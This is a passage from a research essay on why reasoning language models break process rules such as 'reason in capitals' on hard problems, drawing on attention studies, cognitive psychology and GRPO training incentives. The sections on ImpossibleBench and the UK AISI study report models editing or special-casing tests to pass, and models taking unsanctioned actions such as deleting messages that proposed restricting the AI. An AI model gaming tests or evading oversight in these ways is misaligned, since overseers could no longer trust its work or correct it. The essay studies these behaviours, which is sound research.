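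Mittal's recovery to 90–100% is not strong evidence against a fixed limit, because the format that produced it also removed a task. If one added sentence had produced that recovery with the work unchanged, the five arithmetic problems could not have used up everything the rule needs. The recovery does show that the arithmetic alone left these models enough capacity to keep one clearly stated rule. The closing sentence by itself recovered only a few points, which could happen with or without a fixed limit. It is also unclear whether the recovery made the answers worse, because Mittal tabulates accuracy under a rule only for the reminder format.

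Separating the two tasks gives firmer evidence. When Fan had GPT-4o-mini solve hard problems freely and then convert the solution to JSON, accuracy rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, close to the 59.6% it reached in prose. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the loss in open models this way. The model does at least as much work in total, so a fixed limit on work across the whole output cannot explain the loss. A limit on how much it can handle at each step could still explain it, much as people may have coped with six letters by rehearsing them before they began to reason. But the model cannot postpone a rule about its reasoning trace, because the rule applies while it is solving the problem.

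## What happens to the rule inside the model

A language model can look back at the user's instruction every time it produces a token, however long the trace becomes, whereas a person who hears a rule has to remember it. If some limit makes models break rules on hard problems, it must lie in how well the model picks out the rule from the rest of the text, or in how much the rule then affects the next token.

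### How a visible rule can lose influence

An attention head uses its weights to average the information it reads from earlier tokens. If $w_i$ is the weight on token $i$ and $v_i$ is the list of numbers the head reads from that token, the head's output is

$$o = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The model adds the outputs of its heads to the residual stream, a list of numbers it keeps for the current position. Later layers read this stream, and the model computes the next token from its final state.

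How much weight a rule gets depends on how far its score exceeds the scores of other tokens. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, derives the relationship. If one token scores higher than each of $K$ others by a margin $\Delta$, its weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + Ke^{-\Delta}}$$

With a margin of 6.8, a token from the rule gets 90% of the weight among 100 other tokens but only 8% among 10,000. To keep 90% in the longer text, the head needs a margin of 11.4. The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, so a long trace makes it harder, but not impossible, for a head to keep attending to the rule. Among the added tokens, those that best match the head's query take the most weight.

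A model may also follow a rule without attending to the original instruction. If a trace has been in capitals for a page, the recent text makes more capitals likely. Once the trace has slipped into lower case, the same effect makes it likely to stay there.

### Attention to the rule when something goes wrong

*When Thinking Fails* measured attention to rules about the answer. GPT-4o picked out the words in each prompt that stated a rule, and the experimenters averaged the attention weight on those words over all heads and layers. They ran every prompt twice, once with a request to reason step by step and once without, and compared the weights while the model was writing its answer:

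$$\Delta\beta = \beta_{\text{direct}} - \beta_{\text{reasoning}}$$

Attention to the rule was usually lower after reasoning. The average drop was larger on prompts where reasoning had hurt compliance than on prompts where it had helped, especially in the early and middle layers.

Some drop in attention to the rule is inevitable, because reasoning adds text and the attention weights still have to add up to one. But across 13 models and two benchmarks, the length of the reasoning was only weakly correlated with the change in compliance, with correlations between −0.18 and 0.15. The traces came from writing tasks and other instructions, not competition problems, so this does not show that very long traces are harmless.

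The attention measurements cover only two small models, with about 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. The scoring is also flawed. In one published example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an Italian haiku that satisfied every rule, but the scoring counted it as a failure because the reasoning before it contained commas.

In the SUSTAINSCORE experiments, Qi and colleagues found what looks like the opposite pattern, with more attention to the rules in wrong answers than in right ones. For each attention head, they took the smallest set of tokens that held half of the attention weight, then divided the rules' share of that set by the rules' share of the whole text. If the rules make up 5% of the text but 20% of the most attended tokens, the score is 4. In seven models working on mathematics, the gap in this score between wrong and right answers widened towards the end of the answer.

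Competition for attention between the rule and the problem could explain both results. A model would break the rule if it attended to it too little, and get the problem wrong if attending to the rule left too little attention for the problem. But *When Thinking Fails* related attention to broken rules, whereas Qi and colleagues related it to wrong answers. They also looked only at the last four layers, and their score tends to rise as an answer gets longer, because the rules become a smaller share of the text. If the wrong answers were also longer, length could account for part of the gap in scores. A proper test would measure attention to the rule and to the problem in the same outputs, and check those outputs for both compliance and accuracy.

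Even that test would not show that attention caused the failure. A head's output depends on $v_i$ as well as $w_i$, so it can put a lot of weight on a rule and still pass on information that later layers ignore. The failure could also affect attention, since a model that has already gone wrong may return to the prompt and so attend more to the rules in it. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter has to change something inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes.

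### Competition between similar items

Psychologists use the term proactive interference for the way that older information disrupts memory for newer information, as when someone keeps typing an old password. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave language models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat", and then asked for the latest value in each category. The number of updates per category ranged from 3 to 400. The models had only to find the last entry, but their accuracy $A$ fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates $n$:

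$$A(n) \approx a - b\log n$$

Going from 4 updates to 8 lowers accuracy about as much as going from 200 to 400. With few updates, the models' wrong answers were values from just before the last one. With more updates, the models increasingly gave much older values, and eventually values that had never appeared. People's accuracy also falls at first, but it typically levels off.

More updates also make the input longer, so Wang and Sun ran another test that fixed the number of updates and varied only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when reporting two categories, but right less than 5% of the time when reporting 46. Larger models resisted interference better, while the size of the context window (the amount of text a model can take in) made no detectable difference. Telling models to forget or ignore the earlier values helped only slightly.

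Wang and Sun conclude that all these declines reflect a single limited capacity to resist interference, but the evidence for a single capacity is weaker than the evidence for interference. When they made each value longer by joining several words, every model's accuracy fell below 40% at ten words. However, the model had to reproduce all ten words, so accuracy would fall even if it made no more errors per word. This decline could therefore have a different cause from the others, even though the curves are similar.

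Unlike an old value in such a stream, a process rule is not replaced by anything in the prompt. It competes with other instructions and with the model's usual way of writing. Interference would still help to explain why, in the conversations that Xu and colleagues studied, adding rules reduced compliance but lengthening the conversation did not.

### Finding an item and using it

Wang and Sun's results don't show whether models fail to find the latest value or find it and then give a different one. Gong separated these steps with the N-back task, in which a person or model sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter $N$ places earlier. In the 2-back version, the final "r" in "r, t, k, r" is not a match, because the letter two places earlier is "t". The first "r" is a lure, a matching letter in the wrong place.

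Gong tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Performance was measured by

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of true matches that the model reports, $F$ is the share of non-matches that it wrongly reports as matches, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that reports 84% of matches and 16% of non-matches scores about 2, and one that guesses scores 0. The median score fell from 2.57 at $N = 1$ to 0.52 at $N = 6$. At $N = 2$, models accepted 79% of the nearby lures but only 4% of other non-matches.

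Attention too blurred to single out the right position seems to explain few of the model's missed matches. Gong identified the heads that mattered most for the task and checked where they attended when the model missed a true match. For $N$ from 2 to 4, they attended to the wrong place in only 7% to 16% of misses. In the rest, they attended to the right letter, and the error arose in what they passed on or in later layers.

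Lures produced a different pattern. The heads usually attended to the lure, as expected if they search for a matching letter. To avoid the error, the model then had to use information about the letter's position. Gong trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read this information from the residual stream. At $N = 2$ the probe separated matches from lures almost perfectly, and it correctly identified 95% of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches, so the information was present but had little effect on the answer.

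Gong then sharpened the attention of the main heads so that they concentrated more on their highest-scoring tokens, which raised $d'$ by a median of at most 0.05. Removing half of the information identifying the other letters, while leaving the correct one intact, raised it by 0.60. Removing a random part of the residual stream of the same size had no effect. With the competing letters weakened, Qwen2.5-14B did better at 3-back (3.38) than it normally did at 2-back (2.42).

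This is much stronger evidence than a correlation with attention weights. It shows that the limit lies in using an item while similar items interfere. The intervention is not a practical remedy, because the experimenter has to tell the model which item is correct. The task also involves single letters, and the models did not write a reasoning trace.

Wang and Sun suggest that poor resistance to interference is inherent in the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Gong's results count against this, at least for N-back. Small two-layer transformers, trained from scratch on the task with a suitable way of marking position, performed no worse as $N$ rose. A transformer can learn to keep these items apart, but ordinary training evidently did not teach the larger models to do it.

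### Telling a model not to mention something

A prohibition has to name what it forbids, and naming it can work against the prohibition. In people, a forbidden thought can come to mind more easily under mental load. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for a similar effect in nine open models. Each prompt gave a topic and an instruction such as "do not mention sheep", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They then measured how likely the model was to produce the forbidden word next.

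In most of the models, the word was much more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest stretches of text. Text on a related subject produced the strongest effect and repetition the weakest. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no increase. Mann and colleagues call the effect an ironic rebound and report that it intensifies with longer text. Their detailed results don't fit that claim well, because in every model except GPT-OSS-20B the effect had fallen to half its peak within the first quarter of the load range.

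The comparison also cannot show that the prohibition caused the increase, because it lacks a control prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it. Any word is likely to be more accessible just after it has appeared, so a prompt like "write about sheep" could cause an increase too.

In a more informative test, Mann and colleagues disabled attention heads one at a time in Llama-3-8B and measured how the forbidden word's probability changed. Of more than 1,000 heads, about 15 to 20 accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. Early layers mostly made the word less likely, while the middle layers contained some heads that strongly raised its probability and others that strongly lowered it. A rule can therefore influence a model while other parts of the model counteract it.

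Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, included the missing control. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to write about a setting, such as the Arctic, and either said nothing about a concept, asked the model to include it, or told the model not to mention it. The model never named the concept when told not to, compared with 10% of the time when the prompt said nothing about it.

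Probes could still detect the forbidden concept inside the model. A probe using an average over the tokens at the layer with the largest effect scored 0.79 for a forbidden concept and 0.16 when the prompt never mentioned it. The forbidden concept also slightly shifted the meaning of the output. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

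Ramnauth and Scassellati found that, across models and methods, concepts the model was asked to include were generally easiest to detect, forbidden ones came next, and absent ones were hardest. A full human-style rebound would make forbidden concepts more accessible than requested ones, which they did not consistently find. Some attention heads did attend more to a concept when the prompt forbade it, but Ramnauth and Scassellati warn against treating attention as proof of influence. They also leave open whether the model needs the lingering information to obey the rule. The writing tasks were easy, so a stronger rebound might appear under heavier load.

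### Stating a rule and then breaking it

A model can also state the rule and still break it. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, asked a model for a poem about a curious cat with a title in double angle brackets, fewer than 13 sentences and no commas. Its reasoning mentioned all three rules, but the poem had no title, 15 sentences and many commas. Distance from the instructions probably doesn't explain the failure, because the reasoning had just restated them. After training that rewarded it for following each rule, the model planned a similar poem and followed all three rules.

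Ren and colleagues chose this single example to illustrate a wider pattern. They also had GPT-4.1 rate how well models' reasoning matched their responses on two benchmarks, and the ratings rose after training. This suggests that recognising a rule and carrying it out are partly separate steps, although another model's ratings measure the gap only roughly.

Some apparent gaps have a simpler cause. In another example from *When Thinking Fails*, a user asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for an advertisement with no commas, and asked it to begin by repeating the request above. The model restated both instructions in its reasoning, but then copied the request along with the sentence asking for the repetition, and that sentence contained a comma. Without reasoning, it left that sentence out and followed both instructions. The advertisement had no commas either time, so the model seems to have copied too much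 rather than lost track of the rule.

Tests of executive function show a similar contrast between holding information and acting on it. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave classic psychological tests to six open models from 2024 without letting them reason first.

| Test | What it requires | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward digit span | Repeat a list of digits | About 7 digits | Nearly perfect at 50 digits |
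| Backward digit span | Repeat the list in reverse | About 5 digits | 11 to 20 digits for most |
| Card sorting | Infer a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes | 70–80% correct | 27–44% correct |
| Flanker, conflicting letters | Respond to the middle letter and ignore the others | 93–96% correct | About 40–60% correct |

In the card-sorting test, the models often kept using the previous rule and did not improve as they saw more feedback, which resembles the behaviour of people with poor cognitive flexibility. On the flanker test, they were nearly perfect when the surrounding letters called for the same response as the middle one. Their mistakes on the other trials may come from failing to ignore the surrounding letters, but de Langis and colleagues point out that the models may also have had trouble working out which letter was in the middle. Larger models did better on the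 memory tests but not on card sorting or the flanker test. The scores also varied with the wording of the prompt, and a model that can reason before responding might do much better.

### The kind of capacity that could be limited

The least plausible version of the capacity account is that models have a memory store of fixed size. Models can reproduce 50 digits, and when they missed a match in Gong's experiments, they had usually still found the right letter. A hard problem is therefore unlikely to push the rule out of a model's memory the way extra digits push earlier ones out of a person's.

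Interference has the best support, because Gong improved performance by weakening the competing information. If interference also affects process rules, the content of a trace probably matters more than its length. On a hard problem, the trace includes failed approaches, partial results and new plans, all written in the model's usual style for mathematics. Work that has little in common with the rule should do less damage. That could explain the dual-task results, in which the same second task impaired one model and left another almost unaffected.

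Weak control is harder to separate from interference because both can produce the same error. When information about a lure's position is present but barely affects the answer, the other letters may be too strong, or the model may make too little use of the position. This also brings the capacity account closer to the priority account, since how strongly a rule counts against its competitors depends partly on training.

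None of these experiments intervened on a process rule while a model was solving a hard problem. One could stop a trace after a failed approach and replace that approach with neutral text of the same length and style. If the model then followed the rule more often, the failed work had been interfering with compliance. If compliance stayed the same, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps the difficulty of the next step or the model's reasoning habits.

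## When solving the problem wins over keeping the rule

A student who has to write out the working for a maths problem in capital letters can do so however hard the problem is, but may decide on a hard one that capitals aren't worth the trouble. On the priority account, a model likewise breaks a rule it could keep because solving the problem counts for more. Psychologists' theories of how people might weigh a rule against a goal help to show when a harder problem would lead the model to break the rule.

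### What keeping a rule is worth

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, propose that people weigh the likely gains from mental control against its cost. Control keeps someone working towards a goal despite distractions and habits, as in the Stroop task. A control signal specifies which task to support and how strongly. Its expected value is

$$\text{EVC}(\text{signal}, \text{state}) = \sum_i \Pr(\text{outcome}_i \mid \text{signal}, \text{state})\,\text{Value}(\text{outcome}_i) - \text{Cost}(\text{signal})$$

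The state is the person's current situation, including the task's difficulty. The cost rises with the strength of the signal. People tend to avoid tasks that need a lot of control, and sometimes give up a reward to do so.

Suppose an examiner gives the student 10 points for a right answer and 2 for writing only in capitals, and we subtract points for the student's effort.

| Problem | Plan | Chance of right answer | Chance of keeping the rule | Cost of effort | Expected value |
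|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Ignore the rule | 95% | 0% | 2 | 7.5 |
| Easy | Follow the rule | 94% | 90% | 3 | 8.2 |
| Hard | Ignore the rule | 60% | 0% | 4 | 2.0 |
| Hard | Follow the rule | 45% | 90% | 5 | 1.3 |

The student does better by following the rule on the easy problem but not on the hard one, although they could follow it equally well on both. If the examiner gave 3 points for capitals, following the rule on the hard problem would be worth 2.2 points, and the student should follow it again, even though that lowers the chance of a right answer.

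More generally, let $k$ be the chance of keeping the rule when the student tries, $V_R$ the value of keeping it and $V_A$ the value of a right answer. If following the rule lowers the chance of a right answer by $\Delta p$ and adds $\Delta C$ to the cost of effort, it is worth following when

$$k V_R > \Delta p\, V_A + \Delta C$$

With these numbers, the student should drop the rule once it lowers the chance of a right answer by more than 8 percentage points. If capitals lower accuracy by only 1 point on the hard problem, as they do on the easy one, the student should keep using them. A harder problem changes the decision only if it makes the rule more of a burden. The rule might obstruct the solution, compete with it for a limited resource, or take more extra effort to follow. If capitals added 2 to the effort penalty instead of 1, the student should drop them even if they had no effect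 on the answer.

The theory also counts later rewards, but at a discount. If the 2 points for capitals arrived much later and the student valued them at half, dropping the rule would be the better plan even on the easy problem (7.5 against 7.3).

Most of the evidence that Shenhav and colleagues review concerns the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, the brain region they think estimates these values. In one experiment, its activity increased with both the difficulty of a task and the reward on offer. This fits the idea that people weigh effort against reward, but the experiment didn't test whether this leads them to drop side rules.

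*An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues, 2013) suggests why keeping a rule might mean giving up more as problems get harder. The mental processes behind executive function can serve only a few tasks at once, so using them for one task means giving up the next-best use. Kurzban and colleagues argue that people feel this opportunity cost as effort, which leads them to cut back. The attention that goes into capitals has no better use on an easy problem, but on a hard one the student could use that attention to look for another approach.

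*When do we experience effort?* rejects the idea that the feeling of effort signals opportunity costs, but people could still weigh those costs without feeling them as effort. Opportunity costs arise only if capacity is limited in some way, since otherwise people could do everything at once. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* combines limited energy, opportunity costs and structural limits such as bottlenecks, and adds that the processes behind effort may weaken with prolonged use.

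### Shielding a goal from its rivals

People may also lose sight of a rule because they are committed to another goal. *Forgetting all else* (Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski, 2002) reports six studies of goal shielding, in which activating a goal that people are committed to makes their other goals come to mind less readily. Shielding was stronger when people were more committed to the main goal, and weaker when another goal helped with it. A rule that helps to solve the problem, such as checking each step, should therefore survive better than an unrelated one. But shielding also helped people achieve their main goal.

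Goschke and Dreisbach (2008), in *Conflict-Triggered Goal Shielding*, looked for the same effect at difficult moments within a task. Arrows appeared to the left or right of the centre of a screen, or above or below it. Half of the 40 students had to report which way each arrow pointed, and the other half had to report its position. All of them also had to press the space bar whenever a particular cue appeared, such as any arrow below the centre. On some trials the arrow's direction and position conflicted, as when an arrow on the right pointed left.

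The students missed more cues on trials with a conflict, especially when the cue depended on the feature they were supposed to ignore, such as a location cue when they had to report direction. Goschke and Dreisbach had predicted this, because blocking out a distracting feature should also hide any cue that depends on it. If conflict only made the task harder, there would be less reason to expect students to miss one kind of cue more often. Goschke and Dreisbach describe this blocking, which they call shielding, as automatic, so the students may have put one goal ahead of the other without deciding to.

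### The search for a limit on willpower

Research on willpower shows that it can be hard to tell whether people break a rule because they can't keep it or because they put something else first. The theory of ego depletion, introduced in 1998, proposed that self-control uses up a limited resource, so people who have just exerted self-control should do worse on the next task that requires it. In the usual experiment, only some participants need self-control for the first task, and everyone then does the same second task. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, report that their earlier meta-analysis found an effect of $d$ = 0.62. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the depleted group did worse than about 73% of the comparison group. Another meta-analysis found signs that small studies had exaggerated the effect, and its corrected estimate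 was close to zero.

Large replications added to the doubts, starting with *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* in 2016, which involved 2,141 people in 23 laboratories. Critics objected that its tasks were uncommon in this research. For *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues therefore asked experts to suggest suitable tasks. Some of the 36 laboratories had people cross out the letter "e" in a text, following instructions that varied in difficulty, and then measured how long they persisted with unsolvable puzzles. The others had people write a story, with or without difficult instructions, and then answer questions that required careful estimation.

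Across 3,531 people, the ego depletion effect was 0.06 and not statistically significant. The data were four times more likely under no effect than under the modest effect (about 0.30) the researchers used for comparison. These results exclude 30% of the participants, under criteria set in advance. With everyone included, the effect was significant but still only 0.08. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) argues that the experiment does not settle the question.

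Longer and harder work seems to produce a larger effect. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had people spend 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding task that required them to look away from targets, then tested how well they could hold back a response. Effect sizes ranged from 0.31 to 0.35 across 14 samples and 2,078 people.

Even if the effect is real, it does not prove that people have run out of anything. Vohs and colleagues describe a rival theory, that exerting self-control reduces motivation. Supporters of ego depletion have also changed their explanation. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024) calls the effect well established but emphasizes conserving a resource more than exhausting it. Someone who is conserving a resource still has some left, and might use it if the next task mattered enough.

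This history does not undermine the research on doing two things at once. Ego depletion is about how people perform after a demanding task, whereas dual-task research is about how they perform during one, and the dual-task findings are much better established.

### Right answers and kept rules

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* presents evidence that models often sacrifice following the rules for getting the right answer, or the reverse. It sorts every output from four models by whether the answer was correct and whether the model followed all the rules. Outputs that met both conditions were rarer than correct answers that broke a rule, and rarer than wrong answers that followed all the rules.

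But two difficult things will seldom coincide even if neither affects the other. If a model solves a share $c$ of the problems and follows the rules in a share $h$ of its outputs, and the two are independent, then

$$P(\text{both}) = hc, \qquad P(\text{correct only}) = c(1-h), \qquad P(\text{followed only}) = h(1-c)$$

A model will succeed at both less often than it answers correctly but breaks the rules whenever $h$ is below one half, and less often than it follows the rules but answers incorrectly whenever $c$ is below one half. The table applies these formulas to the overall rates of the four models and, for comparison, to the more successful Qwen3-14B.

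| Model | Followed all rules | Correct | Both, if independent | Correct only | Followed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.9% | 32.1% | 9.0% | 23.2% | 18.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1% | 31.7% | 5.4% | 26.2% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 28.4% | 14.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 13.6% | 51.9% | 7.0% | 44.9% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7% | 64.3% | 32.6% | 31.7% | 18.1% |

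If solving the problem and following the rules were independent, three of the four models would still show the reported pattern. The exception, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, would succeed at both slightly more often than it would only follow the rules, but two fewer joint successes among the 420 items would reverse that difference. Qwen3-14B would succeed at both more often than at either one alone, because it is better at each. The pattern therefore mostly reflects low success rates and is weak evidence about whether the models sacrificed one objective for the other.

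Mixing easy and hard problems can hide a trade-off between solving the problem and following the rules. Suppose a model solves 60% of easy problems and follows the rules on 40% of them, while both rates are 10% on hard problems. If half the problems are easy, and solving and rule-following are independent at each level of difficulty, the model will do both in 12.5% of outputs. Multiplying its overall rates (35% and 25%) gives only 8.75%. A trade-off could therefore lower the actual rate from 12.5% to 8.75%, and the two would look independent in the overall results.

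A better test would be to run a model many times on the same problem with the same rule. If the model followed the rule less often in runs that reached the right answer than in runs that didn't, that would be evidence of a trade-off, but it would not show whether the model could have solved the problem while following the rule.

### Coding tests that contradict the instructions

A clearer way to study priority is to make the two demands incompatible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this with programming tasks. Automated tests normally check that code does what its written specification requires, but *ImpossibleBench* alters some of them to contradict the specification. In one task, a function had to count the whole numbers from 10 to 20 that met certain conditions. The right answer was 2, but the altered test required 3.

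The experimenters told the models to follow the specification and not to modify the tests. A model could pass only by breaking its instructions, so the pass rate measures how often it cheated. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or redefined equality so that every comparison came out true.

The tasks came from two existing benchmarks. LiveCodeBench has short, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench has realistic repairs to larger projects. When one expected value was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench ones. The SWE-bench tasks are more complex, but the models also had more tools and files to work with there, so the gap may not be due to difficulty.

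The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models cheated. On LiveCodeBench tasks with two contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts that all prohibited changing the tests. With the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest prompt told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to tailor the code to it. With that prompt, GPT-5's rate fell from as high as 92% to 1%, and o3's fell to 33%. The prompts made no significant difference to performance on the original, solvable tasks.

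The priority account predicts GPT-5's result. The model followed the specification on the same problems when the prompt gave the specification more weight. A lack of capacity would not easily explain this, since the strict prompt gave the model more to consider. But the strict prompt also made the task clearer. The loosest prompt asked the model to follow the specification and pass every test. Doing both was impossible, so choosing the tests partly resolved the contradiction. The next prompt dropped the demand to pass the tests, and both models still cheated more than 85% of the time, so the contradiction cannot be the whole explanation.

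Stricter instructions helped less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the tasks with contradictory tests, compared with 66% under a looser prompt. For Claude Opus 4.1 the figures were 50% and 55%. Some models improved more when they could flag a faulty task for a human and stop. GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Flagging a task ended the run, which also removed any later chance to cheat. Still, a model that can finish acceptably without passing the tests has less to gain by breaking the rule.

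Allowing repeated attempts, with feedback on the failed tests, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail, though more attempts also mean more chances to cheat. The rates varied widely between models, all of which date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

### Incentives and clear instructions

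The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied a wider range of situations in *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, which describes over 600,000 runs with 23 models in 11 simulated environments. The researchers randomly switched 12 features of each situation on or off and measured how often models took unsanctioned actions. These are actions that violated norms or the intentions of the people in the scenario, such as deleting messages that proposed restricting the AI.

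Six of the features were strategic, meaning they affected what a model could gain from such an action if it were pursuing a goal. They included a conflict between the AI's goals and its operators' goals, a threat to shut it down, and monitoring. The other six included the date of the scenario and the instructions about how to behave. Each group accounted for roughly half of the changes in behaviour, although its share ranged from about 30% to 70% across models and depended on which features the researchers had chosen.

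The most influential strategic features were giving the model an explicit goal and implying that the humans had different aims. Each multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by about 1.5, which would raise a 10% rate of misbehaviour to about 14%, or a 40% rate to 50%. The most influential non-strategic features were an instruction not to do things that humans would disapprove of, and whether the prompt encouraged the model to act independently or to consult people.

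Both results fit the priority account, since a stronger incentive makes breaking a norm more worthwhile and a clearer instruction gives the norm more weight. Neither change obviously makes the work harder, so the capacity account gives no reason to expect either result. But deleting a message is a different kind of failure from slipping into lower case during a long calculation, and capacity may matter more for the slip. The effect of clearer instructions also suggests that some unsanctioned behaviour comes from misunderstanding what people want.

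UK AISI acknowledges that it has less evidence about why these features matter. A conflict between goals might make a model more likely to delete a message because deletion serves its goal, or because the conflict reminds the model that it could delete the message.

### What would give "priority" a meaning

When a model solves a problem but breaks a rule, saying that the answer had priority may only restate what happened. Theories of human choice have the same weakness, because a researcher can always pick benefits and drawbacks that fit a decision after the fact. Independent measurements can help. Shenhav and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by McGuire and Botvinick, in which the more strongly a demanding task activated the anterior cingulate, the more people later avoided it.

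For models, an experimenter could look for a stable exchange rate between rules and answers. Leaving out the cost of effort, the earlier condition implies that a model will drop a rule when it lowers the chance of a right answer by more than

$$\Delta p^* = \frac{k V_R}{V_A}$$

The experimenter could use problems of equal difficulty to test rules that obstruct the solution to different degrees, and find the point at which the model starts to break them. If it does so when following the rule lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points, the same limit should apply to other problems where the rule and the answer matter just as much, and it should double if the rule becomes twice as valuable. If the limit had to be set separately for every kind of problem, "priority" would explain very little.

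The experimenter would also have to separate how much a model gains by breaking a rule from how noticeable the opportunity is. Every prompt could mention the forbidden shortcut in the same words, with only the consequences of taking it varied. If the model still took the shortcut more often when it had more to gain, being reminded of the shortcut could not fully explain its behavior.

Evidence from inside the model would also help. If strengthening one internal signal made a model follow a rule on hard problems, without changing how well it followed the rule when it had no problem to solve or how well it solved problems when it had no rule to follow, then that signal would probably be part of what determines whether the model prioritizes the rule or the solution. We don't need this evidence to conclude that GPT-5 was able to follow the specification on the LiveCodeBench tasks, because results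 with the strict prompt already showed that.

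## What training rewards and what it leaves unrewarded

Training determines how much weight a language model gives to following a rule and how much it gives to getting the right answer. DeepSeek-AI trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem. That comparison can unintentionally make a model more likely to break a rule.

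### From rewards to updates

GRPO repeats four steps for each training problem:

1. The model writes a group of attempts.
2. A scoring procedure gives each attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$. With an outcome reward, this is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training program calculates each attempt's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average $\bar{r}$, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma_r$ of the group's rewards:

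$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely. Extra terms keep each adjustment small.

Suppose the prompt requires the model to reason in capital letters, and the model follows this rule in 10 of 20 attempts. If the problem is easy and all 20 attempts reach the right answer, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and training favours neither keeping the rule nor breaking it. The same happens if all 20 attempts fail.

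On a hard problem, attempts that keep the rule might succeed 10% of the time and attempts that break it 20%. A typical group then contains three right answers. The average reward is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.357, so each right answer has an advantage of 2.38 and each wrong one −0.42.

| Attempts | Number | Right answers | Total advantage | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the rule | 10 | 1 | −1.4 | −0.14 |
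| Broke the rule | 10 | 2 | +1.4 | +0.14 |

The scoring procedure never checked for capitals, but the update makes breaking the rule more likely. Chance could reverse this in any one group, but the effect builds up over many groups.

More generally, let $q$ be the share of attempts that keep the rule, and let $p_k$ and $p_b$ be the success rates of attempts that keep it and break it. If we treat keeping the rule as a single choice, the average push on the log odds of keeping it is proportional to

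$$q(1-q)\,\frac{p_k - p_b}{\sigma_r}$$

However hard the problem is, outcome-based training discourages following a rule if doing so lowers the success rate, and has no effect if it makes no difference. Training reinforces a rule that helps, such as checking each step. In the earlier condition for when a rule is worth following, an outcome reward sets the value of keeping the rule to zero, so any loss of accuracy counts against it. The priority account and the training-signal account could therefore describe the same process, in which training leads the model to prioritize the answer.

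GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a trace slips into lower case a third of the way through and still reaches the right answer, the slip earns as much credit as the step that solved the problem. This is a problem of credit assignment, or working out which parts of an attempt deserve the reward. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* that a single local mistake that leads to a wrong answer can likewise discourage a lot of sound reasoning.

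### If the training problems come without rules

The example assumes that some training prompts tell the model how to reason. If none do, the model has no such instructions to follow or break during training, so training cannot directly teach it to ignore them.

To explain why compliance falls with difficulty, the training-signal account needs training to produce an exploratory style on hard problems, which it still can. If trying several approaches in ordinary prose succeeds more often on hard problems than a short, direct attempt, training makes that style more likely there. On easy problems both styles succeed, so training favors neither. To follow a later request to reason in capitals, the model then has to override a stronger habit on hard problems than on easy ones.

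Which rules a model breaks should depend on whether its training prompts included rules about how to reason. If they did, the model should have learned to break the ones that lower its accuracy, but it had no reason to drop the rest. If they didn't, it should break any rule that clashes with its usual style, even when following the rule wouldn't lower accuracy, and keep rules that happen to fit. Developers seldom publish their training prompts, so outsiders usually can't tell which case applies.

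### Compliance after training on mathematics

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* describes an experiment that trained four small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics in several ways and then tested them on MathIF. The training problems came from a collection of about 40,000. For fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, the experimenters collected long traces from QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, and kept about 18,000 that reached the right answer. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with outcome rewards. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, whose compliance fell furthest.

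| Training | Strict compliance on MathIF | Average accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95% | 13.59% |
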